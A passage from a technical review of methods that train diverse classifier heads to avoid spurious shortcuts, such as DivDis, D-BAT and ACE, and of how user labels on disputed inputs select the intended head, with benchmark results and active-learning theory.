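Because a picture has thousands of pixels, however, two models can have perpendicular gradients without differing in any way that matters. If one model relied on one pixel of a handwritten digit and another on the pixel next to it, their gradients would be perpendicular, but both would still be relying on the digit. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, on gradients that pointed towards unnatural changes, such as a change to an isolated pixel. They used unlabelled pictures to estimate how natural images vary.

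They tested this on collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a car or truck. In training, each tile alone predicts the label perfectly. Models trained in the standard way used only the digit. For each tile, the table gives the accuracy of the best model, chosen using test labels, when the other three tiles are random. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

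| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Car or truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular gradients, 16 models | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Both gradient penalties, 8 models | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Trained on a set where only that tile is informative | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 |

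The fine-tuning drops the penalties and trains each model on the parts of the pictures it was most sensitive to, which brings the models close to the limit for every tile. Teney and colleagues expected DivDis and D-BAT to fail on this test because the original experiments with those methods had trained only two hypotheses. With four heads, DivDis learned something from three of the tiles, though it barely beat guessing on cars and trucks. With two heads, it did worse on all four tiles.

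Lee and colleagues found that the original gradient method failed on collages with twice the width and height. With 16 models, it scored between 49% and 52% on everything but the digit, while DivDis with four heads still reached 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing. The test did not include the second penalty, which Teney and colleagues designed to handle the many irrelevant directions. DivDis also had the advantage of unlabelled collages whose tiles were independent of one another.

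### What DivDis and D-BAT achieved on images

In Lee and colleagues' main tests, the spurious cue was completely correlated with the label in the training data. They gave DivDis two heads and used 16 labelled target examples to choose between them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Shortcut | Standard training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Background | 7.0 | 82.4 ± 1.9 |
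| CelebA: mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0 | 85.6 ± 1.1 |
| CelebA: "attractive" | Smile | 41.1 | 68.5 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA: wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 | 67.1 ± 1.9 |
| CelebA: heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0 | 73.5 ± 2.6 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 22.8 | 71.5 ± 2.5 |

The labels used for selection cannot explain the result on Waterbirds-CC, because the same kind of selection had hardly helped with two independently trained models. But half of the unlabelled target pictures were mismatched, which is close to ideal for DivDis. On wavy hair, DivDis did slightly worse than standard training and much worse than Group DRO, which reached 83.7%. Standard training did fairly well there, so the cheekbones may have been a weak shortcut.

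On the MNIST-CIFAR task, where the single-model methods had done no better than guessing, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on the photographs. The researchers mapped which part of a picture influenced each head and found that one head used the digit and the other used the photograph.

Results were more mixed on the unedited datasets, where the correlation was incomplete. On ordinary Waterbirds, DivDis reached 85.6% accuracy in the worst group when the researchers chose its settings using group labels, and 81.0% when they used average accuracy on labelled target data. On ordinary CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the shortcut, it reached only 55.0% either way. JTT reached 81.1% there when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% without them. DivDis therefore depended less on group labels in that test, but 55.0% is poor for a task with two classes.

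The gain on chest drains was small. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain, and it was almost unchanged for patients with one, at 0.902 against 0.904. Even this gain relied on unlabelled X-rays that the researchers had selected so that half showed a drain, which requires someone to have identified the drains already.

D-BAT also did best where the shortcut always matched the label in the training data but not in the target data. In the table, "standard" is the better of two models trained in the standard way. The second D-BAT column gives results for unlabelled pictures from a different setting than the test. All figures are average accuracy in per cent.

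| Task and intended cue | Standard | D-BAT, unlabelled pictures from the test setting | D-BAT, other unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits: shape | 12.3 (27.1 with five digits) | 90.2 | 90.1 (five digits) |
| Digit and clothing: clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit and photograph: photograph | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds: bird | 86.0 | 88.7 | – |
| Camelyon17: tumour | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
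| Office-Home: 65 kinds of object | 50.4 (51.7 in the second test) | 51.1 | 51.7 |

In the photograph task, the other unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and similar subjects beside the digits, but no cars or trucks. The second model still scored eight points above guessing, so the unlabelled data need not show the classes. But these pictures were much less useful than pictures of cars and trucks in new combinations. Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose between the two models, so these results also depend on labels from outside the source.

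Camelyon17 is the most realistic of these tests. The task is to find tumours in microscope images of lymph node tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. DivDis reached 90.4 ± 1.8%, against 86.7% for the best of the other methods that used unlabelled images. Both DivDis and D-BAT, which scored 88.8 ± 1.4%, took their unlabelled images from the benchmark's validation set. The difference between their scores is no larger than the variation between runs. Teney and colleagues' gradient method reached only 82.5%, but it used features from a fixed network on which standard training scored 68.4%, so it gained 14.1 percentage points over standard training.

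D-BAT's 13-point gain on Camelyon17 is hard to interpret. The best weight for its penalty was one millionth, the smallest value the researchers tried. With so little weight, the penalty can barely affect training until the model fits the source images almost perfectly, so such a large gain is surprising. Nobody had identified a specific shortcut in these images, so the accuracy alone does not show whether the second model had found a different cue.

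Disagreement can also warn of unfamiliar inputs when nobody chooses between the models. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models to recognise five kinds of object, then tested them on pictures from an unrelated collection. The combined predictions of ordinary ensembles often had more than 90% confidence, while those of D-BAT ensembles mostly had less than 70%. On familiar objects, the D-BAT ensembles were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensembles. The D-BAT ensembles had the advantage of also training on unlabelled pictures of five other kinds of object.

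### ACE across mix rates and on ordinary Waterbirds

Daniels and colleagues compared all three methods on six tasks with complete correlations: a set of points on a plane, two kinds of joined pictures, Waterbirds-CC, a CelebA task and a version of MultiNLI. They varied the mix rate of the target data from 0.1 to 1 in five steps and trained each method three times at each rate. They measured accuracy on both the intended concept and the shortcut, because diversification is meant to find both. They used test labels to decide which head stood for which concept.

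The results mostly followed the table of penalties. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5, and D-BAT at 1. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, ACE beat them all at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. The 0.1 bound was valid at every mix rate, but ACE's accuracy with it fell as the mix rate rose, probably because it left most of the mismatched inputs unconstrained.

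D-BAT also had low typical scores across the range. How much its second model can differ depends on what the first one learned. If neither cue is much simpler than the other, the first model may use a mixture of both, and the opposite of that mixture does not correspond to a single clear concept. D-BAT was also at a practical disadvantage because each of its two models trained with half as many passes through the data and half the batch size of the other methods.

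They also tested the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, where 5% of the training pictures are mismatched. The figures are percentages and include the spread between runs.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
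| Standard training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

The worst-group scores of DivDis and of ACE with the higher bound are too close to separate, given the spread of eight points for DivDis. ACE was clearly better at learning the background. Its other head recognised land and water with about 91% accuracy, compared with 73% for the corresponding DivDis head. This matters if a user may turn out to want a model that classifies the background, or if the developer wants to see clearly what the competing rule was.

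None of these scores is impressive for a developer who only wants a model to classify the bird. Gourabathina and colleagues' method had reached 90.1% in the worst group without group labels. When the source data contain mismatched examples, methods that use those examples directly appear to be the better choice.

Daniels and colleagues' scores for the rival methods are also much lower than those in the methods' own papers. Lee and colleagues reported at least 81.0% for DivDis in the worst group, against 67.7% in this comparison, and Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% for D-BAT on average, against 60.2%. Some of the difference must come from tuning. The earlier teams chose their settings using labelled data that resembled the target, whereas Daniels and colleagues used only source labels and unlabelled target data. Their rule is stricter and more realistic, but it favours ACE because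 ACE's target loss measures success more directly.

D-BAT's score also depended on how cleanly its first model had learned one cue. When Daniels and colleagues gave the first model background labels for the training pictures, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, close to that of the other methods.

To choose a suitable bound for ACE, Daniels and colleagues propose training with several bounds and comparing the loss on held-out data. In theory, the loss stays level while the bound is below the true mix rate and rises once the heads have to disagree on ordinary inputs. The signal was strong on the joined pictures and moderate on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA. However, the team knew the true mix rates when they chose the cut-off for an acceptable rise, so the rule has not had a fair test on new data. This method also requires many training runs, which reduces the advantage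 of needing so few labels.

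## How does a disagreement show what the user meant?

After diversification produces one head that classifies by the animal and another that classifies by the ground, the developer can ask the user to label a photograph on which the heads disagree, such as one of a cow on sand. The label "cow" supports the head that classifies by the animal, and "camel" supports the other.

### The selection procedure

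Selection is the second stage of DivDis, and Lee and colleagues carry it out in four steps:

1. Run every head on the unlabelled target inputs.
2. For each input, add up the distances |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| between the predictions of all pairs of heads.
3. Ask the user to label the m inputs with the largest totals.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these labels right.

If the animal head gives a cow on sand a 95% probability of being a cow and the ground head gives it 10%, the distance is 0.85. If they give a cow on grass 97% and 94%, the distance is 0.03. The cow on sand therefore comes near the top of the list.

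With more than two heads, the total disagreement is largest where the heads split evenly. If four heads are all certain of their answers, a two-against-two split produces four disagreeing pairs, while a three-against-one split produces three. An input that splits the heads evenly is also more useful to ask about, because either answer counts against half of them. But the procedure picks all m inputs at once, so they may all separate the same heads and leave others tied. A developer can avoid this by asking about one input at a time and dropping the heads that get it wrong.

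The labels choose between finished heads and do not train them. Once they have identified the best head, more labels bring no improvement.

### What one answer is worth

People make mistakes, so an answer is evidence rather than proof. Suppose that two heads are equally likely to be the intended one, that the user's answers are right with probability a, and that mistakes are independent. If n more answers favour the animal head than the ground head, the odds in favour of the animal head are

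odds = (a / (1 − a))ⁿ

| Share of answers that are right | Confidence after one answer | After two that agree | After three that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 96.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 77.1% |

If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, two answers are both right with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01. When they agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%. Two answers that contradict each other cancel out. The errors must be independent for this calculation to hold. A user who has misunderstood the task will give the same wrong answer every time, so ten such answers give no more evidence than one.

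This arithmetic applies only to mismatched inputs. If one target photograph in ten is mismatched, a developer who asks for labels on random photographs needs ten on average to get an informative one. With 16 random labels, the number that Lee and colleagues usually used, there is an 18.5% chance that none is informative, and getting that chance below 5% takes 29 labels. If the heads have learned the two concepts well, the top-ranked photograph will be mismatched.

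Lee and colleagues also prove a guarantee for random questions. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. With two heads and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, this gives 36 labels for a gap of 0.5 and 877 for a gap of 0.1. The guarantee covers heads that make errors of any kind, which is why it asks for so many more than the 29 labels above. The number of heads matters much less than the gap, because N appears only inside a logarithm.

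### Query by committee

In *active learning*, a program chooses the examples that a person should label. Choosing them by disagreement between models goes back to 1992, when Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky's *Query by Committee* trained a committee of models on the same examples and asked for the label of an input that split the committee in half. It then retrained the committee with the new label and repeated the process.

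Their argument starts from the *version space*, the set of all rules of a chosen type that fit every example so far. If a share v of the version space answers "yes" to an input, the label provides on average

−v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v)

bits of information. This is zero when all the rules agree. It reaches its maximum of one bit when v is one half, because either answer then eliminates half of the version space. Nobody can usually measure v directly, but a committee drawn at random from the version space gives an estimate.

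A guessing game shows how much the choice of questions matters. The learner tries to find a hidden threshold between 0 and 1 from labels that mark numbers as above or below it. A learner who always asks about the middle of the remaining range halves that range each time. If the numbers are random instead, more of them fall outside the range as it shrinks, and the learner already knows the answer for those. The table gives the average chance that a threshold drawn from the remaining range will misclassify a new number.

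| Labels | Random questions | Halving questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.033% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 0.00003% |

Seung and colleagues found the same pattern for the perceptron, a simple classifier with a straight boundary. With random examples, the error fell in inverse proportion to the number of examples. When a committee chose the examples, the error eventually fell exponentially, although a committee of two did hardly better than random examples at the start. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that two members are enough for an exponential fall as long as the information per question stays above a fixed positive level.

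Saving labels this way requires more computation. As the members improve, they agree more often, so the program has to search through more unlabelled inputs to find a disagreement. The search time is inversely proportional to the error.

The theory assumes that the labels are always correct, that the version space contains the true rule, and that the committee is a random sample of the version space. Ordinary neural networks do not meet the last condition. Separately trained networks can share a shortcut, as on Waterbirds-CC, and then they agree on mismatched pictures, so the user is never asked to label one. Diversification is a way to build a committee that disagrees on these pictures.

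The number of questions also depends on how the competing rules overlap. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies systems in which a network reads symbols, and logical rules restrict what those symbols can mean. In one example, four symbols stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in an unknown order. The training data show only that the first and fourth add up to 3, and that the second and third do too. Eight readings fit, and seven are shortcuts. If the user says that the first symbol is 0, the fourth must be 3, and a question about the second symbol decides between the two remaining readings.

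Takemura and colleagues prove that asking about the most disputed symbol never takes more questions than there are shortcuts, because each answer eliminates at least one shortcut. In good cases, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of shortcuts. Their proof assumes a complete list of the competing readings, which nobody has for a neural network trained on photographs.

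### How few labels DivDis needed

Lee and colleagues varied the number of labelled target pictures from 4 to 128 on the completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. They compared DivDis with standard training on the source data plus these pictures, and with DFR, which refits the last layer. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either of the others with 128. The researchers chose the pictures in a way that favoured the other two methods, giving standard training only mismatched ones and DFR equal numbers from each group.

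But DivDis had also trained on unlabelled target images, which the other methods did not use, so it needed labels only to choose which head to keep.

On the MNIST-CIFAR task, one label on the most disputed picture was enough to find the head that used the photograph. Choosing pictures at random worked with 32 labels. This is more than the mix rate of 0.5 would suggest, since half of the random pictures should be mismatched, probably because the photograph head was itself wrong on up to a quarter of the pictures and so some labels counted in favour of the digit head. Such errors should be rarer at the top of the ranking, which contains pictures on which both heads are confident.

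### Choosing by eye

A user can sometimes choose a head without labelling anything. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that most influenced a network's answer, to see which MNIST-CIFAR head used the digit and which used the photograph. A user who wanted a classifier of cars and trucks could choose the right head by looking at the heat maps for a single training picture, even though both heads gave it the same label. The heat maps for six more training pictures were just as clear.

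This kind of selection needs no target labels. If a dataset already includes outlines of the objects, a program could compare them with the heat maps automatically. The method suits cues that occupy different parts of a picture. It would be much less helpful if the shortcut were the overall brightness or colour, which has no particular location.

In a well-known but apocryphal story, the Pentagon trained a network to detect tanks using photographs of tanks hidden among trees and photographs of trees alone. The network did well on the original photographs but failed on new ones, because all the original tank pictures were taken in the same weather and it had learned to use brightness as a shortcut. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman built a detector like this in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They fine-tuned a pretrained image model on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests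 on dark days. The model separated the training pictures perfectly, but it confused tanks and forests on unlabelled pictures in which brightness was less strongly correlated with tanks.

Software from Aligned AI, the company that later developed ACE, then found a second classifier that also fitted the labels. Leask and colleagues looked for the unlabelled pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most: one that the original classifier labelled a tank and the new classifier labelled a forest, and one where the answers were reversed. If the original classifier relied on brightness, these should be a bright forest and a dark tank. The two pictures were enough to show which classifier recognised tanks, and the new classifier sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly.

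The example shows that a person does not have to suspect brightness beforehand, because the conflicting pictures make it visible. It is weak evidence, though, because the post reports no accuracy figures and does not explain how the software found the second hypothesis.

### Asking with a single uncertain model

Some methods find mismatched inputs without a committee. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, fine-tuned one pretrained model on a small labelled set and asked for labels for the inputs on which it was least confident. They added the newly labelled inputs to the training data, fine-tuned the original pretrained model again and repeated the process. The table compares this method with asking for labels for random inputs.

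| Task | Gain in average accuracy, in percentage points | Factor by which it reduced the labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 | 5 |
| Identifying species in wildlife-camera photographs | 9 | 1.8 |
| Detecting people, with buildings and trees as shortcuts | 2 | 1.6 |
| Predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews | 1 | 1.3 |

On Waterbirds, accuracy improved mainly for birds on mismatched backgrounds, where it rose by 25 points. The model had selected these pictures far more often than random sampling would have.

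Pretraining was essential in these experiments. Without it, choosing questions by the model's uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random, and sometimes did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could identify the bird and the background much more accurately from a pretrained network's internal values than from an untrained network's. This suggests that pretraining helps because a model that already responds to both cues becomes uncertain when they conflict. A model that has learned only the background would confidently misclassify a gull in a forest, so its uncertainty would not select that picture for a question. Some training pictures had mismatched birds and backgrounds, so the experiment does not show whether a single model's uncertainty would select the right questions if the two always matched in training.

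Finding mismatched examples does not guarantee that a model will learn from them. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labelled examples and added 500 in batches of 100. Three established methods of choosing which examples to label produced batches with 30% to 54% mismatched examples on average, compared with 3.6% for random choice. On the MNIST-CIFAR task, this raised accuracy on mismatched pictures from 25% to about 41%. On Waterbirds, one of the three methods reached 39.1%, compared with 43.8% for random choice.

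Chew and Wang give two reasons for such results. A batch of 100 makes up only about 2% of the training data, so it has little effect on the average loss, and a large network can simply memorise it. Their own method keeps the queried examples separate:

loss = L_old(θ) + L_new(θ − η ∇L_old(θ))

Here θ is the network's weights, L_old is the loss on the examples the network already had, and L_new is the loss on the new batch. The second term is the loss on the new batch after a trial step of size η that improves the fit to the old examples. Training therefore favours weights from which learning the old examples also helps with the new, mismatched ones. Later batches build on the objective from earlier rounds.

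This method raised accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds pictures from 39.1% to 69.0% without changing how questions were chosen. With random questions, it raised accuracy from 43.8% to 57.8%, so part of the benefit does not depend on choosing good questions. DivDis avoids dilution and memorisation because its labels never enter the training data, but it cannot produce a model better than its best head.

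### Committees drawn from Rashomon sets

For simple models, a program can list every rule that fits the data well instead of relying on a few training runs to find them. In *REALITrees* (2026), Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues did this for small decision trees, which classify an example through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Their committee is the Rashomon set, which contains every tree whose score, a combination of its error and its size, is close to the best. Trees with better scores get more weight in the vote, and the program requests a label for the example on which the weighted vote is most evenly split. Each new label changes the Rashomon set, so the program lists the trees again every time.

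Across 20 real datasets, the median number of labels needed to reach a given share of the possible improvement was less than half the number for random questions. The results were also more consistent than those of committees made by training trees on random subsets of the data. On some datasets, those committees needed more than twice as many labels as random questions.

### When the largest disagreement is the wrong question

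Ranking inputs by disagreement ignores how much the answer matters. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied a related choice in peer review. A language model scores a scientific paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and a human reviewer has time to judge only a few of them. The aim is to predict the average score that reviewers gave the paper. In their simplest model, the value of asking about an aspect is

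value = (effect on the outcome)² × (variation in human judgment that the AI scores do not predict)

This formula does not include the size of the gap between AI and human scores. If a language model always scored clarity two points too high, it would disagree with people about every paper, but a developer could correct the scores by subtracting two points, without asking anyone.

Tan and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which aspects to ask about on 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. With two questions per paper, asking about the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement gave an average error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than ranking aspects by the formula. That difference is large, because with one of the language models, using all ten human judgments instead of only AI scores lowered the average error from about 0.70 to 0.48. The human judgments were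 scores that a language model had extracted from published reviews, not new answers from reviewers.

The study concerns disagreement between an AI and a person about parts of one case, so it applies to rival hypotheses only by analogy. The objection is weak when there are two hypotheses, because every input they disagree on helps to decide between them, but it matters more when there are several. Suppose heads A and B differ moderately on a third of the target photographs, while A and C differ completely on one photograph in a thousand. The DivDis ranking puts the rare photographs first, although choosing between A and B would affect far more of the model's answers.

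*CODA*, a method for choosing among many existing models, addresses part of this problem (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025, *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*). It keeps an estimate of how often each model confuses each pair of classes, and uses it to calculate the probability that each model is the most accurate. For every unlabelled input, CODA calculates how much each possible label would reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, then requests a label for the input with the largest expected reduction. A disagreement among models that are already unlikely to be the most accurate therefore has little effect on which input CODA chooses.

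On 26 tasks, fewer than 25 labels were enough to find a model within one percentage point of the best more than half of the time. The initial ratings come from comparing each model with the consensus of all the models. If most of them share a shortcut, the one model that learned the intended concept could start with a poor rating that the first labels would have to overcome.

A formula for the value of a question can also miss rare but serious issues. The rule that Tan and colleagues tested never selected a question about ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned ethics. They recommend that organisations decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge.

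### What the user has to know

Selection works only if the user can answer the question. Almost anyone can label a cow on sand, but only a specialist can say whether an X-ray without a chest drain shows a collapsed lung, and specialists disagree. In the peer-review study, predicting the average score from one reviewer's judgments of all ten aspects gave an error of about 0.7, no better than using the AI scores alone. A user who is right on only 60% of difficult cases would have to answer more than 50 questions on average to give the same confidence as two agreeing answers from a user who is right on 90%.

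The user may also have no settled view. Mismatched inputs are unusual by definition, and someone who asked for a cow classifier may never have considered whether a statue of a cow should count. In software, *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) examined 100 cases in which at least two AI methods had disagreed with the reference label. In a task about types of code changes, most of the disagreements arose because the categories overlapped. For example, tidying the layout of code could count as either a whitespace change or a restructuring. Whoever labels such a case is making a new decision about the category, and another person could reasonably decide differently.

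Developers can allow for this by letting users answer "unclear" and not counting those answers. Replacing the user with a language model would not solve the problem, because in the same study, three models given the option chose "unclear" in only 9%, 2% and 1% of cases.

### When no hypothesis is right

Selection always returns a winner, even if none of the hypotheses is the intended one. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on every disputed input, whatever the user had in mind. One label therefore can't reveal that neither head has learned the intended concept, but several labels can. If the user wanted to separate photographs taken by day from those taken at night, the answers would probably match each head about half the time. Sixteen answers would then split 12 to 4 or more unevenly only about 8% of the time, so a clear majority is some evidence that the winning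 head is close to the intended concept.

Questions chosen by disagreement can also be less useful when the right rule is not among the candidates. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the label depended on a weighted sum of 20 features, a rule that small decision trees cannot express well. Every committee of trees did worse than choosing questions at random. The trees disagreed where the available rules differed, but settling those differences did not lead to the true rule.

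In other cases, an unclear request produces no disagreement to ask about. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on short programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. All ten programs a model wrote for a task behaved the same way on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set. A developer who assumed that agreement meant the request was clear would not have asked the user about those tasks.

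## When does forced disagreement fail to find the intended concept?

Most of the tests so far used target data that suited DivDis and D-BAT. Benoit and colleagues varied the target data, the type of network and the number of hypotheses to see when the methods stop working. They assumed selection always picks the best available hypothesis. Low accuracy in their experiments therefore means no hypothesis had learned the intended concept well, so asking the user for more labels would not have helped.

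### What the methods learn from the wrong target data

The simplest example uses points in a square. The intended rule gives "yes" for points in the right half, and the shortcut gives "yes" for points in the lower half. All the labelled points are in the lower right quarter, where both rules give "yes", or the upper left, where both give "no". The rules disagree in the other two quarters. Every classifier is a straight line through the centre, and the first model has already learned the shortcut.

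The first proposition describes the second model for two kinds of target data. DivDis normally trains its heads together, so the comparison with D-BAT used a version that trains them one after the other, to make the comparison fair.

| Target points | Mix rate | Second model, D-BAT | Second model, sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the two disputed quarters | 1 | Intended rule | Diagonal line that cuts both disputed quarters in half |
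| Spread evenly over the square | 0.5 | Shortcut with its answers reversed | Intended rule |

When models are completely certain, D-BAT's penalty for even one agreement is infinite, so at a mix rate of 0.5 the second model has to contradict the first everywhere, even though this makes it wrong on every labelled point. When the researchers trained real models, D-BAT's decision boundary turned gradually from the intended rule towards the reversed shortcut as the mix rate fell from 1 to 0.5.

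Sequential DivDis needs the two models to agree on half of the target points. At a mix rate m between 0.5 and 1, its line makes this angle with the horizontal:

90° − arctan(2 − 1/m)

The line is vertical, as intended, only when the mix rate m is 0.5. Its angle is about 56° when m is 0.75 and 45° when m is 1. On points spread evenly over the square, accuracy is 1/2 + 1/(4m), or 100%, 83% and 75% for the three mix rates.

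A developer could notice D-BAT's failure here because the second model gets training labels wrong. The diagonal line, however, fits every label, so the source data can't be used to detect that it mixes the two cues. In the cow and camel example, a head like this would classify some cows on sand as cows and others as camels.

### How much accuracy the wrong mix costs

The same pattern appeared when Benoit and colleagues trained a small image network on the MNIST-CIFAR task. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values. Both methods fell to chance accuracy as the mix rate approached zero, where the target data contain no mismatched pictures. Using labelled pictures to choose the best penalty weight for each mix rate did not make up for the wrong mix.

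The effect was much smaller on a CelebA task where the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Mix rate 1 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| Sequential DivDis | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Each method lost less than two points between the better and the worse of the first two columns. Uneven group sizes may partly explain this. In Daniels and colleagues' version of the task, dark-haired women outnumber blond men by 49 to 1 among the mismatched pictures. At a mix rate of 1, nearly every picture shows a dark-haired woman, so both concepts give almost constant answers and knowing one barely helps predict the other. With this imbalance, the ideal mix rate for DivDis is 0.96 instead of 0.5. If the target pictures in the earlier experiment were similarly uneven, DivDis was close to its ideal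 conditions in both columns. This would not explain why D-BAT also lost so little.

### Estimating the mix rate

Benoit and colleagues suggest either collecting target data with a suitable mix or combining the two penalties based on an estimate of the mix rate. ACE also needs such an estimate to set its lower bound.

Daniels and colleagues get one by comparing ACE's held-out loss at several bounds. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 target photographs at a mix rate of 0.1, and that one head has learned the animal and the other the ground, each with 99% confidence in every answer. Five mismatched photographs then fall under each way the heads can disagree.

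| Lower bound | Photographs selected for each kind of disagreement | Of these, ordinary photographs | Average loss per selected photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 20 | 3.7 |

Because ACE averages over the selected photographs, the loss rises only when ordinary ones are among them.

In practice the rise is less sharp. The researchers trained ACE with many combinations of the total bound and the bound for the smaller group, then smoothed the resulting losses. They chose the highest bound whose loss was still in about the lowest fifth, a cut-off they call ad hoc.

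Held-out loss was also useful for choosing between ACE models, since it correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on test data. It worked very badly for D-BAT. The researchers suspect that a D-BAT model can "overfit" to the disagreement penalty and score well on held-out target data without learning a useful concept.

### Why disagreement alone cannot be enough

Even with the right mix rate, forced disagreement can still fail because many different hypotheses fit the source data. With two possible labels, 20 unlabelled photographs can be labelled in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and a flexible enough network can produce any of these labellings while classifying all the source data correctly. Only one labelling is the intended one, and requiring two hypotheses to differ rules out very few of the others.

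The second proposition of Benoit and colleagues shows that even a large collection of very different hypotheses may be useless. For N target inputs, it constructs 2N − 1 hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none is right on more than half. With four photographs, there are seven:

| Hypothesis | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
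| *Intended* | cow | cow | camel | camel | 4 |
| A | cow | cow | cow | cow | 2 |
| B | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
| C | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| D | camel | camel | camel | camel | 2 |
| E | camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
| F | camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |
| G | camel | camel | cow | cow | 0 |

The construction uses a Hadamard code, which for N inputs is a set of 2N sequences of N zeros and ones, any two of which differ in at least half of their positions. Flipping the same positions in every sequence preserves these differences, so one sequence can be turned into the intended labelling. Each of the others is then wrong on at least half of the inputs. For 20 photographs, there are 39 such hypotheses, none better than guessing.

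Changing the penalty does not solve the problem. Hypotheses B, C and E are each right only half the time, yet pairs of them satisfy DivDis, ACE and D-BAT. B and C are statistically independent, so their DivDis penalty is zero. They also disagree once in each direction, which satisfies ACE with a bound of 0.5. B and E disagree on every photograph, as D-BAT requires.

The proposition shows that such hypotheses exist, not that training will find them. Networks learn some patterns much more easily than others, and Benoit and colleagues tested whether this still holds under a disagreement penalty. They used a hypothesis to label pictures, trained two new networks on those labels from different random starts, and recorded how often the networks agreed on other pictures. A labelling with no learnable pattern should give low agreement.

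| Labels, Waterbirds task | Agreement between new networks | Worst-group accuracy of the hypothesis, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| True bird labels | 0.84 | 100 |
| Random labels on the target pictures | 0.55 | 50 |
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3 |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9 |
| D-BAT, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 59.1 |
| DivDis, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 81.3 |

Without pretraining, the hypotheses followed patterns that networks learn easily but that did not match the difference between waterbirds and landbirds. Pretraining hardly changed how easy the patterns were to learn, but it brought them much closer to the categories people use.

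### Disagreeing about something irrelevant

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that two heads can fit the source labels while learning to disagree on the basis of unrelated features. Any difference between the source and target data could be enough, for example if all the target photographs come from a new camera with slightly different colours. One head could classify every photograph by the ground. The other could do the same for photographs from the old camera but give the opposite answer for those from the new one. Both would fit every source label and disagree on every target photograph, even though neither had learned to recognise an animal.

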